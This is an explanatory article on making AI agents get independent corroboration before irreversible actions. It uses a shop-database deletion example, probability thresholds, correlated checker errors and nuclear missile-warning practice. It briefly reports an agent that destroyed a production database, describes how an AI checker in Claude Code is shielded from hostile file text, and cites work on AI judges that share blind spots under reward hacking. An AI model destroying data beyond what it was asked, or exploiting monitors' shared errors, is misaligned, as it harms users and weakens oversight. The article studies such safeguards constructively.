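# Requiring independent corroboration before AI systems take irreversible actions

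## What does it mean to corroborate an action before taking it?

Independent corroboration is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through software tools as well as produce text. Before taking an irreversible action, an agent would need support for it from a source other than the one that suggested it. Other fields have long worked this way. Newspaper editors want a second source for a damaging story, and nuclear early-warning centres use two types of sensor to look for incoming missiles.

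There is no agreed definition of an agent, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one practically as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call other programs or send messages. The language model at its centre can only write text. A surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, such as tools for reading files or sending emails. When the model writes a request in the right form, the program carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. Apart from its training, an agent's only information about the situation therefore comes from its users and its tools.

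A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong statement that the reader can notice and ignore, but an agent's mistake changes something, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) stresses that the change outlasts the conversation. In a sample of about a million tool calls, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and often could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Still, it suggests that a rule for irreversible actions would not affect most of an agent's work.

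A developer at an online shop might ask an agent to delete old test databases to save on storage. The agent opens a settings file, finds an entry that lists a database called "orders_2" as a test copy, and prepares the command to delete it. It has the password and the permission to do so. But the entry is out of date, because the shop's engineers moved live orders onto orders_2 last month and nobody updated the file. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a real case in which an agent mistook a production database for a test one, and backups only partly restored it.

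### When is an action irreversible?

The damage from the deletion depends on facts outside the command. If the shop backs up its databases every night, the engineers can restore orders_2 and lose at most a day's orders, plus the hours the site is down. If it has no backups, the orders can't be recovered.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this into a scale with five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing.
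- R1: the earlier state can come back exactly.
- R2: a further action can make up for the change at a known and limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- R4: the consequence is beyond recall or compensation.

R1 has three strict conditions. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of what happened can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

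The author of a public post can delete it within a minute, but outsiders who have read it still know what it said. A bank transfer falls somewhere in the middle, and whether it can be reversed depends on time. The bank may be able to recall the money this afternoon, but not next week, when the recipient has spent it. Even a full refund doesn't help a tenant whose rent arrived late because of the error. An action can also be irreversible without physically destroying anything. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The release of a weapon is at the far end, because no backup or refund exists and the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

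Here, an irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo in the time available without unacceptable expense or loss. People can disagree about what is acceptable. For example, a shop might accept losing a day of orders when its customers would not.

Restoring a good backup can still destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this removed the colleague's edit as well as the agent's. Rating actions in advance is also hard. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the project's own draft labels, and 67 put the tool in a more serious class. Because the only reviewer was also an author, this is weak evidence about which ratings were right. But the disagreement does mean that a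 rule beginning "before any irreversible action" depends on a judgement that people may get wrong.

It is often better to make the action reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only different tools or a different order of work can make a completed action easier to undo, not a cleverer model or a better prompt. The shop's agent could disconnect orders_2, wait a week, and only then delete it. If the shop stops taking orders as soon as the agent disconnects the database, that is also good evidence that the database was live. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot before every destructive step, but acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails and published messages. Corroboration matters most for actions like these, which a snapshot cannot reverse.

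### What the proposal demands

Corroboration is support for a belief or an action from a source other than the one that first proposed it. It arrives through an evidence channel, which is any route for information, such as a sensor, a query to a system, a model or a person. A checker is a model, program or person that reviews the proposed action and approves or blocks it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user is the checker by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model instead checks the commands that simpler rules have not already allowed.

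A source can corroborate an action only if it could have produced evidence against it. Suppose the shop's agent lists all the databases on the server and sees orders_2 among them. The list would be the same if orders_2 were a test copy, so it doesn't show whether the database is live. The time of the most recent order would differ between the two cases. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) builds a method on this difference. Before changing anything, the agent states what the action should achieve and what would prove that claim wrong. It then looks for that contrary evidence with read-only probes, and if it finds any, it withholds the action and reconsiders. This search matters because an agent that looks only for supporting evidence, which is easier, will usually find some.

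The evidence must also be about the specific object the action affects. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent refunding a duplicate charge. The agent needs to know that this charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Details of another charge do not count, even if the numbers match. By this standard, a refund or a deletion can happen to be correct and still be unsupported.

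The evidence also has to come before the action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellations where more than one record could have been the one the user meant. In one set of runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, 63% of its final messages mentioned the other matching record, but by then the user could not undo the cancellation.

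### Asking again, asking someone else, and looking

People use "double-check" for several activities that protect against different mistakes. The easiest is to ask the same source again. The developer's software could put "are you sure?" to the agent before every deletion, and the agent would reread its notes and answer. This can catch a slip, such as a mistyped name or a skipped line, but it cannot catch the stale entry. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) explains that until the agent verifies something, a situation in which one critical fact has changed looks identical to one in which nothing has, so any way of deciding from that information must treat both alike. Thinking more about the same file does not help, just as buying several copies of the same morning paper does not confirm that its report is true. Ludwig Wittgenstein used that image in an argument on another subject,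 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*.

A second judge is a different model, or a colleague, who reviews the agent's plan using the evidence the agent already has. This protects against more mistakes, because the judge might object that "clear out old test databases" hardly covers one that appeared last month, or that the developer never agreed to a permanent deletion. But if the only evidence about orders_2 is the stale entry, even a careful and honest judge can reason correctly from it and approve the plan.

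Some second judges receive even less information than the agent did. The checking model in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' results. Anthropic withheld these so that the agent could not sway the checker and hostile text in a file could not reach it. The company accepts that when a user never named a particular job, the checker cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. In the shop, such a checker would never receive the settings file. It might well block the deletion because the developer had not mentioned orders_2. That would be the right outcome, but the checker would still have no evidence of whether the database was live.

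New evidence about the world would settle that question. The agent could look up the time of the latest order, list the programs connected to orders_2 at that moment, or ask the engineer who runs the shop. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent remembers that a folder is disposable. A listing of the folder shows recent files but does not show whether the path now leads to shared results. Probing the path can resolve this, but asking the agent whether it is sure may not.

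A person can act as a second judge, like an engineer who reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve," or bring new evidence, like an engineer who remembers last month's move. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

New evidence can repeat the original mistake if it depends on the same source. If the agent takes the server's address from the same stale file, its query may go to the wrong machine and find no recent orders, which would make the deletion look safe. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) therefore recommends keeping whatever evaluates a claim as separate as possible from the process that produced it, and says that even imperfect separation can be useful. For orders_2, the deletion tool itself could look up recent activity through a route that the agent did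 not choose and cannot edit.

### How a check goes wrong

A checker can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval allows an action that should not happen, such as deleting the live orders. A wrong block stops an action that should happen, so if the database really was a leftover copy, the shop keeps paying to store it. Wrong blocks can do more harm in other cases. When an agent is trying to shut down a server that is leaking customer records, every minute of delay does damage. A stricter checker generally produces fewer wrong approvals but more wrong blocks. A new source of evidence can sometimes reduce both, which is part of its appeal.

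A false alarm is a warning of something that is not happening. Suppose a monitor reports customer traffic on orders_2, but the traffic turns out to come from an automated test. If the checker acts on this false alarm, it wrongly blocks the action. In missile warning, a false alarm instead encourages the irreversible action, so the danger is a wrong approval.

### Why agreement can be worth so little

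Suppose two newspapers report that a minister has resigned. If each paper sent its own reporter to the ministry, the second story adds a good deal of evidence that the resignation happened. If both printed the same wire report, the second story adds almost no evidence, because any error in the wire report would appear in both. A reader who sees only the front pages may not be able to tell which happened.

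Good sources agree because they follow the same facts, so it is more useful to ask whether they also tend to make the same errors. Two sources are conditionally independent when, once the truth is known, an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains the underlying idea, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made precise. If two events are correlated and neither causes the other, something earlier caused both, and the correlation disappears once that common cause is taken into account. The common cause of two separate reporters' stories is the resignation itself, while the common cause of two copied stories is the wire report, which may be false.

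In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady rejects the general principle that a source adds nothing if it merely follows another, and the objection has some merit. An editor who throws out dubious wire reports gives readers a little evidence by printing one. The follower adds evidence only if it would have been less likely to go along had the claim been false, so an editor who prints every report adds none.

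People are not naturally good at noticing whether sources that agree are independent. *The Illusion of Consensus*, a psychology paper, reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from independent primary sources or was a false consensus. In later experiments, participants did give more weight to independent sources when the experimenters made the independence plain. An approval screen that shows three green ticks doesn't make clear whether the checks behind them were independent.

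In the shop, the three ticks might come from an inventory page, a cost report and a second agent's notes, which all label orders_2 a test copy because they draw on the same settings file. A query for the time of the latest order can also mislead, for example on a night when nobody buys anything. But a lack of orders has nothing to do with whether the settings file is out of date, so the query is better evidence than the three ticks.

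## How much evidence does an irreversible action need, and what do shared errors take away?

Even good evidence, such as the time of the latest order, may not be enough to justify deleting orders_2. How much evidence the agent needs depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The threshold for acting

Let L be the loss if the agent acts and the action is wrong, D the loss if it holds back when the action is right, and p the probability that the action is right. Deleting orders_2 has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of pD. Deleting is better only when (1 − p)L is smaller than pD, which rearranges to:

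p > L/(L + D)

The rule is simpler when stated as odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong), which must exceed L/D. If both mistakes do equal harm, anything better than even odds is enough. Suppose instead that storing a useless copy for a year costs the shop 1 unit and losing live orders costs 10,000. The agent then needs odds of more than 10,000 to 1, or a probability of about 99.99%. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 has odds of only 99 to 1, and each of its deletions would cost the shop about 100 units on average to save 1.

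The probability p has to account for everything that could make the action wrong. For voice assistants, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, define it as the probability that a command was meant for the assistant, came from someone entitled to give it and reached the assistant correctly. The shop's agent likewise has to be right that it has the correct database, that the developer has authority over it and that the record is still true. If it is 99% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, it is only 97% sure of all three, and the odds that the action is right are about 33 to 1. The odds of 99 to 1 used from here on already account for all such doubts.

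So far the agent can only act or give up, but usually it can also ask. Latif and colleagues show that acting is better than asking only when p is at least 1 − κ/(G + C), where κ is the loss from asking, G the gain from a right action and C the loss from a wrong one. With G = 1, C = 10,000 and κ = 0.1, the agent should delete without asking only if the odds that deleting is right are at least about 100,000 to 1. A smaller κ raises this threshold because the agent gives up less by asking. The formula assumes that the answer establishes whether the action is right.

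In the same researchers' tests on recorded audio, a separate decision step cut the share of overheard talk that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The assistant still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming its clarifying questions succeeded, but reducing wrong actions meant turning away some valid requests.

*CATWAY* (2026) gives a robot two thresholds for the probability that a command is right. The robot carries out the command above the upper threshold, refuses below the lower one, and asks in between. The severity of the possible mistakes determines both thresholds, so the robot asks over a wider range of probabilities when a command is more dangerous.

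Asking helps only if the other party knows more. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. These are not always the decisions the agent is least certain about. An engineer who is wrong once in 1,000 such cases would cut the shop's expected loss from about 100 units to about 10. But if the engineer relied on the same settings file as the agent, they would be wrong just as often, and asking would take time without reducing the expected loss.

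An action with a low average loss can also carry a small chance of disaster. The method in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* therefore limits both the expected loss and the probability of serious harm. The agent proceeds only if the action meets both limits and is no worse than abstaining, and it looks for more information only when the information is worth the effort of getting it.

### The value of waiting

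Suppose the shop's accountant will reconcile the week's orders on Friday, which will show whether orders_2 is live. The agent has odds of 100,000 to 1 that orders_2 is a test copy, well above the threshold. But deleting it now has an expected loss of 0.1 units, while storing it for another week costs about 0.02, so the agent should wait. If we replace the cost of asking in the formula above with the cost of a week's delay, the agent should delete before Friday only if the odds are at least about 520,000 to 1.

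The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth preserved. A society that waits can still build later, but once it has built, it cannot use what it learns afterwards. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Claude Henry also identified in 1974. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

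The value, as defined, depends on learning something. If the agent waits a week and nobody looks at the database, the shop loses 0.02 units and gains nothing. A compulsory delay is useful only if someone or some system will collect evidence in the meantime. The trial disconnection described earlier meets this condition.

*Metis AI* argues that systems built to maximise expected value will systematically neglect the value of waiting, because they treat the decision as a single calculation. The criticism is fair for the simple threshold, but only because that threshold compares deleting now with never deleting and leaves out waiting. If "wait until Friday, then decide" is included as an option, it has the highest expected value in the ordinary calculation above.

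Waiting can be irreversible too. Suppose a company laptop full of customer records has probably been stolen, and an agent can erase it remotely. Erasing it by mistake would destroy some unsaved work, a loss of 100 units. If the theft is real, waiting gives the thief time to copy the records, which can't be undone and would be a loss of 10,000 units. The threshold is now 100/10,100, so the agent should erase the laptop if the chance of theft is above about 1%. Waiting for more evidence would risk the larger irreversible loss to avoid the smaller one.

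### What independent checkers add

The shop's agent has odds of 99 to 1 that its action is right, and it needs 10,000 to 1. Suppose a checker approves 95% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. Its approval is 9.5 times as likely when the action is right, a figure called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds by this ratio, so one approval raises the agent's odds to about 940 to 1.

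If a second checker's errors are independent of the first's, its approval multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, to about 8,900 to 1, which is still slightly below the threshold. A third independent approval raises the odds to about 85,000 to 1, far above the threshold, even though each checker lets through one wrong action in ten.

Each checker blocks 5% of right actions, so requiring all three to approve blocks about 14% of them. The requirement is still worthwhile for orders_2. Out of 10,000 proposed deletions, 9,900 would be right and 100 wrong. The shop would lose 9,900 units if it never deleted anything, but only about 2,400 if it deleted with three independent approvals. Most of that smaller loss would come from right deletions being blocked.

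But the 85,000 to 1 figure comes from multiplication, not observation, and the multiplication is valid only if the checkers err independently. To confirm even 10,000 to 1 from experience with reasonable confidence, the shop would need about 30,000 approved deletions without a mistake.

### When the checkers share a cause of error

Now suppose that half of each checker's wrong approvals come from a cause the checkers share, such as the stale settings file, and the other half are the checker's own mistakes. Each checker still approves 10% of wrong actions, so testing any one of them would give the same result as before.

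For 5% of wrong actions, the common cause makes both checkers approve. Their separate slips coincide in about another 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). Together they approve a wrong action about 5.25% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. Two approvals bring the odds to about 1,700 to 1, and further approvals do not help:

| Approvals required | Odds with independent errors | Odds with half of wrong approvals shared | Right actions blocked |
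|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 to 1 | 940 to 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8,900 to 1 | 1,700 to 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 85,000 to 1 | 1,690 to 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 806,000 to 1 | 1,610 to 1 | 19% |

Adding more of these checkers can never raise the odds to 10,000 to 1, because the shared 5% would keep them below 1,980 to 1 even if the checkers never blocked a right action. If the shop required three of them, it would lose about 51,500 units over the same 10,000 proposals, so it would do much better to keep every database.

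Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause, here one half. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, explains in a handbook that the model assumes a common cause disables every component in the group. Reactor risk studies now mostly use models in which a common cause can also disable only some of the group. In the handbook, the commission still considers the beta factor useful where data are scarce, which makes it a reasonable starting point for AI checkers.

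The shop can reach the threshold only if beta is below about 8%. That is hard to achieve, because components that look different can share a small part. In a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant, mentioned in the NRC's handbook, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. But greater separation does seem to help. In the NRC's preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units.

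The source of the next approval therefore matters more than the number of approvals. With two checkers that share a cause of error, the shop's odds are 1,700 to 1. One more check of the same quality, but with independent errors, would raise them to about 16,000 to 1, which a hundred more copies of the original checkers could not do.

The odds in the table fall slightly after the second approval. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They took the error rates of ordinary witnesses from experiments and added a small chance that the parade itself was biased, so that each witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Witnesses at a fair parade make mistakes, so a long run of unanimous identifications is more likely at a biased parade than at a fair one. If 1 parade in 100 is biased and the suspect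 starts with an even chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The researchers cite an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

The biased identity parade example assumes an all-or-nothing fault. The result is weaker if the faulty process still carries some information, as an agent's checks may well do. Still, if every check on an approval screen always agrees, someone should look for a common source.

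### Why separate work produces shared errors

The checkers need not share a file, or even a fault, to make mistakes together. The general formula, which Ghanem applies to AI systems that write and check software, is:

joint failure rate = product of the two average failure rates + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two checkers tend to fail on the same cases. In the shop, the product is 1% and the covariance is 4.25%, which add up to the 5.25%.

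Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use two coins to explain why we should expect a positive covariance. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one makes it more likely that the condition favours tails for both.

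In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the condition that links programs' failures is the difficulty of the input. They imagine a large population of programs that different teams might write for the same task, and define an input's difficulty as the fraction of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams' programs are drawn independently from this population, their average rate of joint failure exceeds the product of their failure rates by the variance of the difficulty. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, so the other may have failed too.

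In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, checkers' errors are unrelated once the exact case is known. That is not enough for conditional independence, because knowing only that a proposed deletion is wrong leaves open whether the mistake is easy or hard to catch. Suppose that 5% of wrong deletions rest on records so convincing that every checker approves them, and that each checker separately approves about 5% of the others. Two checkers would then both approve almost 5.25% of wrong deletions, even though each works alone and neither has broken down.

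Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use a small invented example to show how large the effect can be when failures are rare. A program fails on 0.58% of demands on average. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.0034% of demands, but they actually do so on 0.37% because nearly all the failures fall on a few hard demands.

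Using different methods can reduce shared errors. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways, so that a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose half of the wrong deletions come from stale records and half from misread instructions. One checker queries the live server and approves 2% of the deletions caused by stale records and 18% of those caused by misread instructions. The other rereads the developer's request and has the opposite rates. Each approves 10% of wrong deletions overall, but both approve the same wrong deletion in 0.36% of cases. The covariance is negative, so two approvals bring the odds to about 25,000 to 1, which is better than two independent checkers could achieve.

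Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They made the more modest claim that different methods should still beat identical ones if the individual failure rates are the same. But a different checker can have a higher failure rate. If one of the shop's checkers is paired with a fully independent one that approves 60% of wrong actions, the pair approves 6% of wrong actions, slightly more than two checkers with the shared cause.

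These results are averages over many possible programs and cases, so a particular pair may do better or worse. The theory gives the shop reason to expect shared errors but no way to calculate how many, so researchers have had to measure them, both in separately written programs and in AI models.

### Measuring the dependence

The simplest measure is the coincident-failure ratio, which is how often two sources fail together divided by how often they would if they were independent. A ratio of 1 means they fail independently, and a higher ratio means they fail together more often than independent sources would. The shop's two checkers have a ratio of 5.25.

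The ratio can mislead when failure rates differ. In the invented software example it is about 110, about twenty times the shop's. But when one of those programs fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the shop's checkers. The software ratio is higher mainly because failures are rarer, since with a 10% failure rate the ratio cannot exceed 10.

Ghanem also applies the ratio to a system and its own checker, dividing how often the checker misses the system's own mistakes by how often it misses mistakes that someone else planted. This matters for the worked example because the shop might have measured the checker's 10% miss rate on planted mistakes. If the ratio between agent and checker is 3, the checker approves 30% of the agent's own mistakes. The first checker's approval then raises the odds to only about 310 to 1, instead of 940 to 1.

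Calculating either ratio requires knowing which actions were wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores of a panel of AI judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a bad answer by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would for a better answer. Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. The shop therefore needs test cases with known answers, or evidence from outside the panel.

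For estimates that someone averages, such as several forecasts of how long a database would take to restore, another measure is more useful. If there are n estimates with equally large errors, and r is the average correlation between those errors, the effective number of sources is:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.8. However many estimates the shop collects, they are never worth more than 1/r, or 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

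The formula describes the error of an average, so it doesn't give the chance that every checker approves a wrong action. Afrin and Shihab note that correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine that chance. Suppose each of three checkers approves 10% of wrong actions, and each pair jointly approves 5.25%. Depending on how the pairs overlap, all three might approve between 0.5% and 5.25% of wrong actions. Three approvals give odds of about 17,000 to 1 at the lower figure, which comfortably passes the threshold, but about 1,600 to 1 at the higher figure, which misses it by a wide margin.

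### Choosing a voting rule

With three checkers, the shop could require approval from all of them or from a majority. If their errors are independent, requiring all three is much safer. A majority rule lets through 2.8% of wrong actions and brings the odds that an approved action is right to only 3,500 to 1, although it blocks fewer than 1% of right actions.

Shared errors remove most of unanimity's advantage. With half of the wrong approvals shared, a majority approves just under 6% of wrong actions and unanimity approves 5%. Both leave the odds near 1,700 to 1, but unanimity blocks 14% of right actions, about twenty times as many as a majority does. Neither rule is good enough for deleting orders_2, but a shop using such checkers to catch less serious mistakes would get nearly the same protection from a majority, with far fewer interruptions.

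In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, five programs voting by majority fail about a hundred times less often than one program, but they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Adding voters also makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of all possible programs would fail. In another of their cases, a panel of seven programs works best, and larger panels do worse.

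Diversity among checkers can hurt under majority voting, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of wrong deletion. The first checker misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses kinds 2 and 3, and the third misses kinds 1 and 3. Two of the three checkers miss each kind, so the majority would approve every one of these deletions. Three copies of the first checker would catch kind 3. Requiring all three different checkers to approve would block all three kinds.

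A third rule lets the action go ahead unless at least one checker objects. When every checker answers yes or no, this is the same as requiring them all to approve, since a single "no" stops the action. The rules differ when a checker doesn't answer, because a missing answer stops the action only if every checker must approve. Under the third rule, a network outage that cut off all three checkers at once could let the agent delete orders_2 with no check. Requiring explicit approval is safer for a deletion that can wait until the network recovers. For the stolen laptop, where delay is the worse mistake, the agent should go ahead unless someone objects.

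## How do nuclear early-warning systems confirm an attack?

A government that receives a missile warning can't take back a missile it launches in response, just as the shop can't recover orders_2 without a backup. But waiting may be irreversible too, as it was with the stolen laptop, because incoming missiles could destroy the weapons and kill the leaders needed for a response. American planners have mostly tried to get a second kind of evidence before time runs out. Soviet planners separated the preparations from the launch so that the launch could wait for better evidence.

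### Heat first, then radar

American missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two types of sensor that depend on different physical effects. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, describe the sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Later, ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself and detect the reflection. Radars near the American coasts would detect missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and radars farther north would detect missiles from Soviet territory several minutes after that.

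Infrared satellites and radars tend to make different mistakes. Sun glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it doesn't produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. An old rocket body falling out of orbit can look like an attack on radar, as one did in 1979, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Littlewood and Miller hoped for this kind of difference in software.

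Using sensors that rely on different physics doesn't help when a real missile launch isn't an attack. A test launch produces both a hot plume and a moving object, so both sensors would report it correctly, but their agreement wouldn't show why the missile was launched.

The most detailed public account of later practice comes from SI 534-16, an instruction that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, warns that a newer instruction may have superseded it, though he thinks the basic design still applies. The instruction divides the work into three stages:

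- Detection picks out a possible launch from known satellites and from background noise, such as the aurora.
- Discrimination uses features such as the missile's location and direction to separate threatening launches from harmless ones.
- Notification carries the result to the command centres, by computer or by voice.

Making the system more sensitive catches more launches but also produces more false reports. According to the instruction, this balance can be adjusted, but some false reports will always remain.

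The command centres then bring in more senior people step by step. In the eighteen months to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next step, a threat assessment conference, where senior officers could order early measures to help the forces survive. The last step, a conference that would have included the president, had never happened as of October 1980.

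Public accounts differ on how far a warning can advance when only one type of sensor supports it. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) suggests that data from the main infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president. Both could be right, since waking the president doesn't commit anyone to a launch, but much of the procedure is classified.

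A second satellite watching from a different angle can also help analysts locate a plume in three dimensions and identify the missile. SI 534-16 gives a region the top rating for satellite coverage only if two satellites can provide this "stereo" view of all of it. The second satellite also offers some protection against a fault or a patch of glare that affects only one of them. But both satellites detect heat, so a hot enough fire or explosion could cause false detections by both. A radar track is therefore stronger corroboration than a second infrared view.

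### When speed matters more than certainty

SI 534-16 sets different standards for strategic and theatre warning. Strategic warning, which informs the president about a possible nuclear attack, must be "unambiguous". Theatre warning, which alerts commanders overseas to shorter-range missiles, follows a policy called "assured" warning. Because these missiles arrive quickly, the policy puts speed first and accepts more false reports.

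The difference makes sense given what people do with each warning. Theatre warnings mainly help troops protect themselves, for example by taking cover. A false alarm wastes a little of their time, but they may die if nobody warns them of a real missile, so the threshold for warning them should be low. A false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear launch, so the threshold there should be very high.

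Hayes doubts that the theatre and global warning systems can stay separate. They share infrared satellites and a ground station, so one fault could affect both, and he worries that an error in the theatre system could quickly spread to the global one. Theatre warnings also support attacks on enemy forces, which are harder to reverse than taking cover. He is also sceptical of the instruction's repeated demand for unambiguous information, since real warning data are usually degraded in some way.

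In peacetime, theatre operators must also follow a "two-action release" rule, which requires two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This can stop an accidental press from sending a report, but like the "are you sure?" prompt, it adds no new evidence.

In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action. A few seconds can matter when a missile is minutes away, but one extra button press can't take much time, and a false report may do more harm when the people receiving it already expect an attack. The instruction leaves that trade-off to the commander.

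### What the second sensor costs

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The northern radars that the United States deployed in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning (National Security Archive, 2019), so waiting for them would have used up about half of the flight. Satellites later gave an earlier first warning, but radar confirmation still had to wait until the missile came within range. Missiles launched from submarines could arrive even sooner and, as Hart and Goldwater noted, could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts.

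Checking the warning and deciding how to respond must both fit within the same half-hour. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, gives the president two or three minutes at best to weigh the options if the United States wants to launch its land-based missiles before Russian warheads reach them.

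### A command that launches nothing

The Soviet Union had even less warning time because it had no radars far beyond its borders. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how its planners dealt with this. In peacetime, the launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, the General Staff's command centre would check it and set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, who could then issue a "preliminary command". This command opened the communication channels for a later launch order but did not launch anything itself.

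The command centre would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which would normally mean nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could issue a launch order only after this confirmation, and they could still decide against it. For example, they might not have retaliated after a single explosion, because it could have been an accident.

Detecting nuclear explosions provides much stronger evidence of an attack than a second report of approaching missiles. A faulty satellite or radar can't cause a nuclear explosion, and a test launch that looks like an attack won't end in one.

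Postponing the launch extends the deadline, so leaders can decide with evidence that doesn't exist yet when the alarm sounds. The trial disconnection of orders_2 has the same advantage. Faster or better sensors can make a warning more likely to be correct by the deadline, but they don't extend it.

The plan required Soviet leaders to absorb the first explosions before responding, and it depended on enough weapons and communications surviving. The Soviet Union therefore strengthened its missile silos, built backup command centres and developed Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to missile silos by rocket. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, but expected those to be able to destroy 80 American targets.

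The preliminary command was a preparatory step, safer than a launch, but it could also make a later mistake easier. It removed a physical barrier to launching and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order, though only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Soviet planners discussed making this response automatic, but documents from the 1980s indicate that the system never operated that way.

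Podvig's account relies on interviews, later books and a few Soviet documents, and not everyone agrees with it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both countries' systems, argued that launching on warning became central to Soviet plans as the sensors improved. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on reliable data about a missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that the older procedure probably remains in place.

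American practice also postpones some irreversible steps. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council pointed out that commanders could recall bombers after take-off, but not missiles after launch. They questioned whether the United States should launch missiles based on a warning system alone. Bombers can take off on an uncertain alarm, which keeps them from being destroyed on the ground and leaves the decision to attack for later.

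### The argument over launching on warning

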